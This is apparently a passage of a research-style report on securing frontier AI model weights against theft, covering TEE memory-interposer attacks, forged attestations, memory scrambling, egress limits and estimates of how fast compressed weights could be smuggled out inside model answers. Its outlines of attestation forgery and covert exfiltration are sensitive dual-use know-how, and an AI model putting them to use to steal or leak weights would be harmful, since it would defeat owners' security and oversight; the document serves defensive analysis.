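An entry can also look normal when the server is in the wrong place. The evidence that Nvidia describes covers the processor, the accelerator and the software, but not their location. A host could start an extra server with genuine chips in a room where its engineers had free access to it. The owner can make this harder by listing the individual chips it expects at each site and refusing all others, although the host could still move a listed chip. The owner can also check that every server that received a key then answered customers' requests.

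### Why splitting the file does not help

A good way to keep backups and master copies of a model is to split the weights file into two files and store them at different sites. The split is easy to do, and each file looks random until it is combined with the other. A thief who copies everything stored at one site therefore gets none of the weights.

Storing part of the weights elsewhere does not help a site that serves the model because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note, the computation requires full access to the weights. The site has to fetch the missing part and combine it with the part it holds before it can answer any requests. From then on it holds a complete copy, so a thief who can read the running server only has to wait until the parts are combined.

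An owner could instead divide the computation, running the first half of the layers at one site and the second half at another, so that neither site holds the whole model. But a model produces one token at a time, and each depends on the one before, so every token would need a round trip between the sites. If the sites are 2,000 kilometres apart, that adds 20 milliseconds per token, or 20 seconds to an answer of 1,000 tokens. At 50 kilometres it adds only half a second, which many users would accept, but sites that close together are more likely to share a host and its administrators. Dividing the model also means that the service stops if either site fails.

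### What chips and clouds support now

On 3 May 2024, a year before the Pattern Labs paper, OpenAI proposed six security measures in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*, one of them was to extend trusted computing to accelerators, so that weights would stay encrypted until they were loaded onto verified chips.

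Much of the hardware now exists. Nvidia supports confidential computing on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so it matters that the protection can cover several together. It can cover up to eight on Blackwell systems such as the HGX B200, and it covers 72 on the Vera Rubin NVL72.

On 21 October 2026 Nvidia added Confidential Bare Metal, which lets a developer run its model on a dedicated server at someone else's site and manage all the software itself. Nvidia says this means the developer doesn't have to trust the infrastructure provider, whereas Anthropic's 2025 version still relied on the host's hypervisor. Jiemian News (2026), a Chinese outlet, reported that Google Cloud was extending support to its machines with Nvidia's GB300 chips, and that Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale also supported Nvidia's confidential computing. The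 AI company Cohere planned to use the bare-metal version in its hosting service.

A cloud may support the feature without a given model using it. Nvidia's announcements also do not apply to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which Anthropic uses to run Claude in addition to Nvidia's chips. An owner that uses several kinds of chip needs separate checks for each, and the weakest checks limit how well it can protect the model.

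Common standards could reduce that work, but they are at an early stage. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

### What the protection costs

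Confidential computing slows a model down mainly because the processor and the accelerators have to encrypt what they send to each other. The arithmetic on the chip runs at almost full speed.

| Source | Accelerator | Throughput lost during inference |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik | H100 | 4–8%, less with larger batches and inputs |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | About 1–3% when well configured, 30–40% with standard software |
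| Nvidia | B300 | 1.0–7.5% |

The H100 figures come from *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025), a study from ETH Zurich. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200, with high overhead for small batches that falls as the batches grow.

Asad and Grunseid, whose company Confidential.ai works in this field, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. They traced much of the slowdown to the commands that the processor sends to the accelerator, each of which took about 12 microseconds longer with encryption. In a test program that sent about 181 commands for each step of text generation, the protected version took 2.41 times as long as the unprotected one. When the program bundled the commands into one, the protected version took only 1.04 times as long. Standard serving software therefore makes the protection look much slower than it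 has to be.

Nvidia advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance with this protection on, but only two of the 14 throughput results in its table reach that level, and the average loss is 3.9%. At a 4% loss, a company that would otherwise need 10,000 accelerators needs about 417 more. That is a real expense while chips are scarce, but it is small compared with the cost of training a model that someone then steals.

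Loading the weights is not a serious obstacle either. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB a second into each accelerator over the encrypted connection, so eight accelerators could load a terabyte in about 13 seconds if storage could supply it that fast. The performance loss is larger in training, at 10–13% on eight accelerators. An owner that kept the weights in a TEE from the start of training, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for the most dangerous models, would take that loss on its largest computing expense.

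None of these measurements shows that the protection works. Asad and Grunseid deliberately left security out of their study. They also describe the weights as encrypted in the accelerator's memory, which contradicts Jain and colleagues' account of the same family of chips.

### Gemini in customers' own buildings

Google's Gemini models are the most prominent example of closed models running on machines in other people's buildings. In August 2025 Google released them for Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that customers install in their own data centres. One configuration is air-gapped, meaning it has no internet connection. According to SC Media, early users include three Singaporean government technology agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI.

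The customer now hosts the hardware and has unlimited time alone with it. If Google delivered Gemini as ordinary files, an employee of any customer could leak it, as an employee of a Mistral customer leaked miqu. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Google's system supports confidential computing on processors and accelerators, using Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, and that customers get audit logs and detailed access controls.

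Most of the public promises concern the customer's data. Nvidia writes that its technology protects users' prompts and fine-tuning data. The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* reports that model owners can also guard against unauthorised access and tampering. The audit logs also serve the customer, but Google would need a log that the customer could not alter.

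An air-gapped site makes that difficult, because its servers cannot contact a key service at Google. Whatever releases the key has to be in the customer's building. In Nvidia's design for proprietary models at customers' sites, the developer likewise places its keys in a key management system on the premises. An HSM's resistance to tampering matters most here, because the device is in the hands of the party it is supposed to keep out. Google could not withdraw a key remotely, and would learn of a suspicious release only when someone brought the log out. But a thief would also have no internet connection over which to send the weights.

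The number of such sites could grow without Google building any. According to TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale brings Gemini on premises via Google Distributed Cloud*, the cloud company Cirrascale now offers Gemini through Google Distributed Cloud. This arrangement puts another company's staff near the machines.

The evidence that the weights are safe there comes from Google, its suppliers and trade publications that report their announcements. No outside laboratory appears to have published a test of whether a customer could extract them. Google could arrange one by giving an independent team an installed system with a dummy model, the same physical access a customer has, and several months to try to extract the weights.

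## Reading weights from a server's memory

Encrypting weights until they reach a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects them only if the processor can keep its memory secret from someone who opens the server. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that used cheap equipment to break this protection on common servers. The attacks obtained signing keys and other small secrets, but none copied a large model. An attacker with a stolen signing key can pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one.

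### The weakness in the encryption

Most of a server's data sits in memory modules that plug into slots on the main board. A TEE encrypts what it writes to these modules and decrypts what it reads back. All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a module and its slot. The interposer exposes only encrypted data, but this data is still useful to an attacker because the encryption leaks some information about the contents.

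In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) traces the problem to deterministic encryption. Under the same key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext (encrypted data). An attacker who sees the same ciphertext there twice therefore knows that the value is the same. If the data can take only a few values, the attacker can build a dictionary that matches each ciphertext to its value. Programs often handle a signing key a few bits at a time, so the dictionary can be short.

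Many server processors also do not check that the data they read from a memory address is the data they last wrote to it. If an interposer returns an old ciphertext (a replay), or one from another address, the processor decrypts it and uses the result.

Intel used to sell a TEE for personal computers that varied the encryption with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel moved to a weaker kind, without this variation, so that servers could protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. Large AI models need the extra protected memory, so they get the weaker encryption.

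### Three attacks on protected memory

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the Battering RAM interposer for about $50. It makes two addresses point to the same place in memory. Intel (2025) acknowledged that this lets an attacker read and write arbitrary memory protected by SGX, Intel's TEE for single programs. KU Leuven (2025) warns that the attack leaves no trace and that an attacker could get the physical access it requires through data-centre maintenance staff.

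WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, passively reads memory traffic. It recovered an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of hardware, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer who builds systems on TEEs. Both attacks worked on third-generation Intel Xeon servers with DDR4 memory, so owners could still hope that newer machines were safe.

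Four weeks later, TEE.fail extended the WireTap method to DDR5, the current type of server memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They also had to modify the server's operating system, so a technician who can open the case but cannot log in does not have enough access for the attack. A host has both physical access and control of the operating system, as does anyone who buys a server.

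| Attack | Systems tested | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | About $50 | Read and write access to SGX memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An SGX signing key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel's attestation keys, and signing keys from a program on AMD |

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is what a model's owner would normally use. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key used to certify a machine's attestations from a fifth-generation Xeon that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. They could then sign any statement about what a machine was running. According to the forum post, the attack took about 15 minutes, and a statement they forged with nonsensical software fingerprints passed at Intel's highest level of trust.

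Researchers took signing keys from OpenSSL, a standard cryptographic program, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 processor. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the software that manages virtual machines, but it can't hide the ciphertext that travels along the wires between the processor and memory.

### What a forged attestation could unlock

An Nvidia accelerator signs its own attestation, but TEE.fail showed how to pass Nvidia's check without extracting Nvidia's key. With a forged Intel attestation, Chuang and colleagues could present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. This let them pass the check while running AI software with no TEE protection. They demonstrated the attack on applications built with dstack, a tool for running programs in TEEs.

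The researchers did not try this attack against a service that guards a commercial model's weights, but the steps are easy to see. An attacker buys a server, extracts its attestation key and uses it to claim that the server is running the owner's approved software. If the owner's key service accepts this claim from any genuine chip, it sends him the data key, which decrypts a copy of the weights that he has stolen from storage. He would still need a network route to the key service, but he could do all of this without entering a data centre, so closing sites would barely reduce this shared weakness.

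A list of approved chips blocks this version of the attack. Sakurai points out that the manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to one chip, so a forged statement still identifies the chip whose key the attacker stole. If that chip is not on the owner's list, the key service can refuse the request. The attacker then has to get at one of the owner's approved machines, so the risk again depends on the number of sites and how well each one is guarded.

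An attacker can also decrypt the weights directly by stealing the data key, a small secret that passes through the TEE's memory. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack on Secret, a blockchain network whose validators all share one master key. They extracted a single node's private key from its protected memory and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. A model owner that uses one data key at fifty sites has the same weakness, because a key stolen from one site could decrypt the weights stored at any of them.

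### Why a key is easier to steal than a model

Copying the weights themselves through an interposer would be much harder. Intel's servers need at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels in total, to enable TDX or SGX. The TEE.fail equipment could monitor only one channel, so the researchers steered the data they wanted onto it. That is practical for a key but not for a terabyte of weights.

The dictionary method also works better on keys than on weights. The processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, each big enough for eight two-byte weights. Even if each weight had only 1,000 plausible values, a block could hold 1,000⁸, or 10²⁴, different combinations, which is too many for any attacker to put in a dictionary.

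While a model is in use, its weights are in the accelerator's memory most of the time. On the large accelerators that serve frontier models, this memory is sealed into the same package as the chip, with no slot where someone could insert a board, and none of the three attacks reached it.

Large secrets can leak too. Battering RAM makes the processor decrypt the data, so the length of a dictionary doesn't limit the attack, although the paper does not report using it to copy a model. HyperTheft, a 2024 attack listed in a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, extracted model weights from patterns in ciphertext. It worked on neural networks far smaller than today's language models, but attacks on cryptography tend to improve.

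An attacker might also read data from the links between accelerators. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, confirms that one of Nvidia's protected modes leaves these links unencrypted and that a physical attack could expose the data on them. But the links are proprietary, so equipment to read them is hard to get, and once a model has loaded, they carry mostly intermediate results rather than weights.

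There is no comparable published attack on the memory of Nvidia's large accelerators in confidential mode, but this is weak evidence that they are safe. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Outsiders have had less chance to find its flaws than they had with memory modules that anyone can buy.

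### What the chip makers promise

Intel and AMD both said that their products do not guarantee protection against such attacks. Intel declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM, noting that it had stated the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. Intel (2025) later listed its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as susceptible to TEE.fail, but did not change its position. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced that it planned no mitigations.

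*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, explains that the design treats nearly everything in the cloud as untrusted, but is based on the assumption that whoever physically hosts the machine will not attack the hardware. A TEE therefore protects secrets from an operator who only has access through software, but may not protect them from one who physically tampers with the machine.

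The manufacturers have a fair case, because stronger encryption would reduce speed and use more memory for every customer, including the many whose servers are physically secure. But owners of AI models want TEEs largely because the machines belong to someone else, and the exclusion removes the protection when the host is the attacker.

A quick fix is unlikely. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change how existing processors encrypt memory. Some newer Xeons have an integrity mode that makes tampering detectable, which TDX can use (Intel, 2026). Intel recommends this mode against attacks like Battering RAM. It should help much less against TEE.fail, because an interposer that only reads data leaves no tampering to detect. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for robust hardware fixes.

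In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reported an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that uses software alone, without an interposer. It extracts the secret seed from which a chip derives its attestation keys. Because the chip uses that seed to derive a separate key for each firmware version, a thief who has the seed can claim to be running the latest, repaired version. An owner with Milan servers should probably take those chips off the approved list.

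*DisARMed* (Henes, Bowden and colleagues, August 2026) presented an attack on Arm processors that also makes two addresses share one place in memory. The attack was launched from an ordinary program without access to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and compromised both the kernel and TrustZone, an Arm technology for isolating secrets. Earlier attacks of this kind needed kernel access.

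### Guards, cameras and repair records

If the chip doesn't stop a physical attack, the data centre's physical security has to. An owner with one site can inspect it and get to know the people who repair the servers. An owner with fifty sites depends on many more technicians, most of whom work for someone else, and a thief needs only one of them to open a server for him.

The forum post adds that having more operators makes a shared secret less safe, even though it makes a calculation more reliable, since one honest operator can expose a wrong answer.

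Large cloud providers make the technician's job difficult. The post says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control, and that Amazon and Microsoft have comparable protection. An outsider would have to get equipment past all of this, fit it to a live system and retrieve the data, probably with several people's knowledge. The danger is greater at a small host with one night guard, or during a repair, when an open server doesn't look suspicious.

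Guards also do little against a government that can give the host orders. The post uses the example of national security letters, which are secret US demands for records. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. However, these letters cover only certain kinds of records and could not compel a company to hand over model weights, though other legal powers in the United States and elsewhere might.

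An attacker normally has to switch a server off to fit an interposer, because ordinary servers do not allow memory modules to be removed while running. This helps the owner detect tampering, because the server must request the key again when it restarts, and the owner's key service records the request. The owner could refuse the key after any unexplained shutdown until two people had inspected the machine. Numbered seals and switches that register an opened case would help the inspectors tell whether someone had been inside.

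Servers often restart for innocent reasons, which makes a suspicious restart hard to spot. If an owner has 10,000 servers and each restarts once every three months, about 110 restart every day. Staff could not inspect them all, but software could compare each restart with the host's repair records and planned updates and flag any that these don't explain. Cameras would then show who was at the machine. To guard against the theft by a host's own executives that Habryka described, the owner would need at least some sensors that report directly to it. These checks would all miss an interposer fitted before the server was delivered, so new machines need an inspection too.

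### Proving who controls a machine

An ordinary attestation does not cover a machine's location. According to the post, a protected virtual machine in Google's cloud and one in the forum author's basement could therefore produce attestations that look the same. Microsoft's and Amazon's systems add a signature showing that the machine belongs to their cloud, and Google was reportedly working on something similar when the post appeared. The author says Amazon's Nitro system, which a commenter had cited against Habryka, does not protect against an Amazon insider with physical access.

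Intel's answer is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named company. Three Intel engineers published a draft format for these statements in July 2026, in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026). According to Benny_Intel in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Intel has also released a first tool for extracting the machine identities the statements need. The scheme covers only Intel's processors.

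Sakurai's TEE Anchor does much the same for Intel, AMD and Arm. The company that runs the machines signs a certificate for each chip's unique number, and the model's owner checks it together with the normal attestation. In tests, this added about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. The company can also withdraw a certificate when it sells a server or suspects an attack, without waiting for the chip maker.

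Either scheme would stop the attacker with a server in his basement, with little effort. But they prove who claims responsibility for a machine, not where it is. Sakurai leaves out attackers who can physically reach the company's own machines, so the scheme would not stop a corrupt technician. A dishonest host could also sign for a chip in a private laboratory. An owner worried about its host needs an independent witness, and a project called Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm which machines a provider controls. Doing this for every processor at fifty sites would be slow and expensive.

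### Scrambling the layout with CloakLM

CloakLM, software by Jain and colleagues, protects the accelerator's own memory instead. It is designed to make raw bytes useless to an attacker who has already obtained them from that memory or from the connection between the processor and the accelerator. The attack might come from another customer's server, an accelerator on the same fast network, or a device that someone has attached to the hardware.

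Raw bytes are normally enough to rebuild a model because serving software loads the layers in sequence and puts each one in a long, continuous stretch of memory. CloakLM, by Jain and colleagues, breaks up this order by loading the layers in random order, scattering their 2 MB pages around the physical memory, and filling the connection to the accelerator with meaningless traffic. The accelerator keeps a map of where the pages are, so the model runs as before. With two small open models, the share of address ranges that were physically continuous fell from over 90% to about 2%.

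To test CloakLM, the researchers copied an accelerator's memory and tried to put the pieces back in order. They assumed that the attacker knew the model's architecture and had a correct answer to check against. They rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 MB in that time with it. A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in 32 factorial orders, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵.

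In their other, less direct test, they simulated a device on the connection instead of building one, and used a small image-recognition network that sorts its inputs into two classes. The stolen copy was perfect when the network was unprotected, but shuffling cut the copy's accuracy from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing at random. They did not test an attack from another accelerator on the same network.

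Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in producing text with the protection on, even when the software reshuffled the pages every 1,500 steps or so. Loading the model took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, mainly because of the meaningless traffic. At that rate, a terabyte would take 18 extra minutes over one connection, but a large model loads over many connections at once, which would divide the delay. The same traffic increased the time a thief needed to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

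These results show only that CloakLM defeats the particular methods the team tried. Putting the pages back in order may be easier than the number of possible orders suggests. Pages from the same layer may resemble each other statistically, which would let a cleverer attacker avoid trying every order. If the stolen model is a customised version of a public one, as at Fireworks, the attacker could compare each page with the public original to see where it belongs.

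The map is another weak point. A terabyte in 2 MB pages makes about 500,000 pages, and a map of their order is only about a megabyte. Accelerators normally keep such maps in their own memory, so a thief who copies all of that memory may also have the map, if he can find and read it. Jain and colleagues do not consider attackers who can read the map, and describe their goal as making theft harder, not impossible.

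CloakLM also relies on the operating system, drivers and hypervisor that run the model being trustworthy. It therefore can't protect against an intruder who has taken over the serving machine, or against most attacks by the host, which usually controls the hypervisor. CloakLM makes most sense as an addition to confidential computing, or as a modest defence on chips that don't support it. It wouldn't stop a thief who gets the data key with a forged attestation, because the thief could then decrypt the weights file in its proper order.

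## Moving weights out over the network: compression, traffic limits and output checks

An intruder who can read the weights on a server still has to get them out of the data centre. A dishonest technician might carry them out on a disk, but a remote intruder has to send them over the network. The owner can slow this with an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave in a given time.

### Why a large file is easier to guard

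If the owner limits outgoing traffic to 10 Mbit/s, copying a 1 TB model takes just over nine days, instead of 13 minutes over an unrestricted 10 Gbit/s link. At 1 Mbit/s it takes about three months. The limit only slows the theft, but that gives the owner time to notice it, even if an investigation takes hours, as Hugging Face's did.

Customers need not notice the limit, because a language model server takes in the whole model when it starts up but then sends out mainly text. A 500-word page is about 3,000 bytes, so a terabyte would hold about 333 million pages.

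Egress limits cannot stop the theft of small secrets such as a 32-byte data key, which gets through any limit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who copies an encrypted backup from a backup service and then needs only the key from the main servers. The limit therefore has to cover every place that stores the weights, even in encrypted form.

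How low the traffic limit can be set depends on how much customers use the model. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text a day, or 3 TB a day in total. They assume a model about the size of GPT-4, which takes up 3.6 TB. An attacker who could use all of the service's outgoing traffic would copy out the whole model in 29 hours.

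Limits on individual servers are much tighter. If 10,000 servers share the work equally, each sends out 300 MB a day, and a thief who controlled one of them would need about 33 years to copy out the weights. The limit has to run on network equipment that an intruder on the server can't reconfigure, which is why RAND asks for hardware limits at its fourth security level.

The owner also has to make exceptions to its traffic limits, because at least one system must be able to send out terabytes to copy the weights to each new site. An owner with fifty sites uses that exception far more often than an owner with one, and an unusual transfer is harder to spot among many legitimate ones.

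### Anthropic's limits since 2025

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), which Anthropic published when it released Claude Opus 4, describes the company's egress limits as preliminary and more experimental than its other new measures, many of which were already standard at security-conscious companies. Anthropic hoped to lower the limits until a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would still find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected. Setting the limits had already helped by forcing Anthropic to find out how data was leaving its network.

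Anthropic listed egress limits among its notable security controls in February 2026. In an April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, it wrote that these limits make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The phrase is a rare hint about the size of a closed model. At 2 TB, the smallest size that fits the description, an unrestricted 10 Gbit/s link would transfer the weights in about 27 minutes.

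None of these documents gives the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic has a good reason to keep it secret, since a thief who knew the limit could stay just below it.

It is also unclear whether the limits apply where other companies run Claude. In 2025 Anthropic required its partners to have equivalent security, and listed measures such as audit logs, access approval and protection against insiders. The list, which was not exhaustive, did not include egress limits. On Amazon Bedrock, where Anthropic's staff cannot access the machines, Amazon would have to set and enforce any limit.

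Anthropic suggested in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. In May 2026 it doubted that this was feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of such isolated environments to test how much they slowed its staff, and planned to run some inference in them "in the near future".

Other developers' practices are harder to establish. Rinberg and colleagues name only Anthropic as a company that uses egress limits, but one of the paper's authors works there, and other companies can have such limits without announcing them.

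### How long a hidden theft would take

Brown and colleagues, who work at two American universities and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, calculated how long a theft would take under a strict egress limit. They assume that the attacker has already broken into the servers and can read the weights. The owner allows only as much traffic as customers need and checks that everything leaving looks like a normal answer. The attacker therefore has to hide the weights inside answers to accounts he controls. The time this takes, in days, is:

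T = M × c / (E × N × s)

If the owner has the same chance p of noticing the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing first is (1 − p)ᵀ.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for a text service |
|---|---|---|
| M | Size of the model in bits | 28.8 trillion (1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits) |
| c | Compressed size as a fraction of the original | 1 without compression, 1/32 with it |
| E | Bits sent to each account per day | 240,000 (ten pages) |
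| N | Accounts the attacker uses each day | 200,000 |
| s | Share of those bits that can carry hidden data | 0.1 |
| p | Chance of detection per day | 0.1% |

Multiplying E, N and s gives 4.8 billion bits a day, about the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. At that rate, sending out the full model would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, and the thief would have a 0.25% chance of finishing undetected. Compressing the model to a thirty-second of its size first would cut the time to about 188 days and raise the chance to 83%.

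The theft is much faster if the service also sends out pictures or sound, because these take up far more data than text.

| What an average user receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

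With one image per user, the thief has an 89% chance of success even without compression. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and sound, and limiting the traffic between them. The weights would then have to leave through the narrow text channel, so the times in the first row would apply again. This works only if the language model sends the other systems short instructions, because a model that produces images or speech itself needs the wider channel.

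The 6,000-day figure is too high for models that store their weights in fewer bits. At four bits per weight, as in Kimi K3, a model of 1.8 trillion weights would take 1,500 days to steal without any extra effort by the thief, who would have a 22% chance of success.

These results depend heavily on p, the owner's daily chance of noticing the theft, which Brown and colleagues set at 0.1% because they expected an attacker to keep his activity inconspicuous. If p were 1%, the thief's chance of success would fall from 83% to 15% in the 188-day case, but would still be 96% in the 3.7-day case. Better monitoring therefore helps much more when the weights take longer to send out.

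The number of accounts matters just as much. Brown and colleagues assume an attacker could use at most 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of the assumed users, without raising suspicion. If identity checks limited the attacker to 2,000 accounts, the attack would take 51 years instead of 188 days.

The formula assumes that detection is equally likely however much data the thief moves, although 200,000 accounts should attract more attention than 2,000. It also leaves out the computing needed to compress the model on the owner's own machines, which the owner might notice. Both simplifications make theft look easier than it is. The formula can also make theft look too hard, because it assumes that a working egress limit exists and that the thief has to hide his data. A thief who finds an unmonitored connection faces neither obstacle.

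### How small a stolen model can get

A company that compresses a model for its customers needs the compressed model to work well immediately, but a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with further training on his own computers. Brown and colleagues tested whether this lets a thief compress the model more than a company could. They replaced groups of weights with the closest matches from a short list, rebuilt the model from the list and then retrained it.

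They scored the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing gets about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| | about 1.5 | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. When AQLM, a leading compression method for ordinary use, shrank the same model to that size, the model did no better than guessing. The retraining alone can't explain the difference, because a model with random weights still scored 25.6 after the same training.

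However, the compression did more damage than the MMLU score shows. On ordinary web text, the probability that the compressed model gave to the correct next token fell by about a third on average.

The larger model did much worse. At about 1.5 bits per weight, it lost 22 points and scored below the compressed small model, which took up roughly a sixth of the space. The 22 points may overstate the loss, because Brown and colleagues retrained the larger model on 50 million tokens and the smaller one on a billion, and a thief with a big budget could retrain for longer. But the test does not support the idea that a frontier model would still perform well after 32-fold compression, which leaves half a bit per weight. Even the small model lost eight points at slightly more than that.

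Brown and colleagues also suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights. They base this only on reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original weights and the rebuilt ones. The error stayed low even when they compressed the weights to 0.1 bits each, and in another family of models it fell as the models got larger. They did not have the resources to test whether the rebuilt Llama model could still answer questions. A low average error is a hopeful sign for a thief, but the model could still work poorly, because small errors in many layers can add up and a few weights can matter more than millions of others.

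The loss of quality from compression also has to be judged against the good open models a thief could download legally for free. If compression makes a stolen frontier model no better than those, he has taken a large risk for nothing. For text services, if 14-fold compression did little damage to quality, exfiltration would take 429 days and have a 65% chance of success. This estimate is more cautious than 188 days and 83%, but it is still based on a very small model.

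Owners can try to make their models harder to compress. Brown and colleagues retrained a small model so that its rows of weights were less alike, which made it 3–10% harder to compress. If the compressed file grew by 10%, the transfer would take 206 days instead of 188, and the thief's chance of success would fall from 83% to 81%.

### Stealing from several sites at once

Brown and colleagues do not consider how many sites hold the model. The calculation below extends their formula to several sites.

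Suppose that one site alone would take T days, and that the thief controls k sites and can send the same amount from each. He takes a different part of the model from each site, so he finishes in T/k days. If the sites detect him independently, the chance that none of them raises an alarm on a given day is (1 − p)ᵏ. Over T/k days, this gives:

((1 − p)ᵏ)^(T/k) = (1 − p)ᵀ

If an alarm at any site ends the whole theft, using more sites makes the theft faster but no less likely to be detected than using one. In the 188-day case, a thief using ten sites would finish in 19 days and still have an 83% chance of avoiding detection.

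Faster exfiltration gives the owner less time to fix the flaw that let the thief in, and gives the thief a newer model. Rinberg and colleagues warn that, in an extreme case, 10,000 servers could each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can respond.

Adding sites doesn't always add capacity, though. If ten sites share the same 100 million users, each sends a tenth of the traffic, and the owner can lower each site's limit to match. A thief in one site would then need 1,875 days to copy out the compressed model, and a thief in all ten would need 188 days. If each site has a 0.1% chance per day of detecting the thief, the theft has a 15% chance of success in either case, compared with 83% if one large site served everyone. Spreading out the service can therefore make this kind of theft harder, as long as the owner lowers the limits and watches each small site as closely as it would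 have watched the large one.

The result is very different if the sites do not share alarms. An alarm then closes one site, but the thief keeps what he has already taken and gets the rest from the others. He fails only if all k sites catch him before he has finished. The work still takes T site-days in total, during which he sets off pT alarms on average, so his chance of success is approximately:

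e^(−pT) × (1 + pT + (pT)²/2! + … + (pT)^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

For the uncompressed text case, pT is 6. With ten sites to try instead of one, a thief can set off alarms at nine and still steal the weights from the tenth.

| Sites the thief controls | Days if no alarm sounds | Chance if sites share alarms | Chance if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.25% | 6.2% |
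| 10 | 600 | 0.25% | 92% |

For the compressed model, three sites without shared alarms are enough to raise the chance from 83% to 99.9%.

The thief first has to break into all these sites, which is much harder than breaking into at least one, unless they share a flaw or an administrator. Real alarms would fall between the two extremes, because an owner that finds an intruder at one host would normally warn the others, though perhaps only after days. The owner also needs to add up suspicious traffic across sites, because each site in this example loses only a fraction of the model.

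An owner could try to keep stolen parts of the weights from working together. Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023 that servers regularly switch to a different version of the weights that gives exactly the same answers. This works because some pairs of weight tables affect the model only through their product, just as 6 × 4 and 12 × 2 both make 24. Parts taken from different versions don't fit each other. An owner could also give each site its own version.

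Unfortunately, the product is the same in every version, and Brown and colleagues show that a thief can use it to convert the parts into a common form. They tried this on one layer of a small model and got it working again after a few dozen training steps. Repairing all the layers at once was much harder, so the scheme might take a thief some effort to defeat, but they conclude it is not enough by itself.

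### Checking answers against a trusted copy

An egress limit caps how much data leaves, but stolen data hidden in answers looks like ordinary traffic. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether the model produced the answers that were sent out. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the computer derives its random choices from a starting number called a seed. A second computer with the same model, question, settings and seed should therefore choose nearly the same tokens. An attacker who hides data in an answer has to change some of its tokens.

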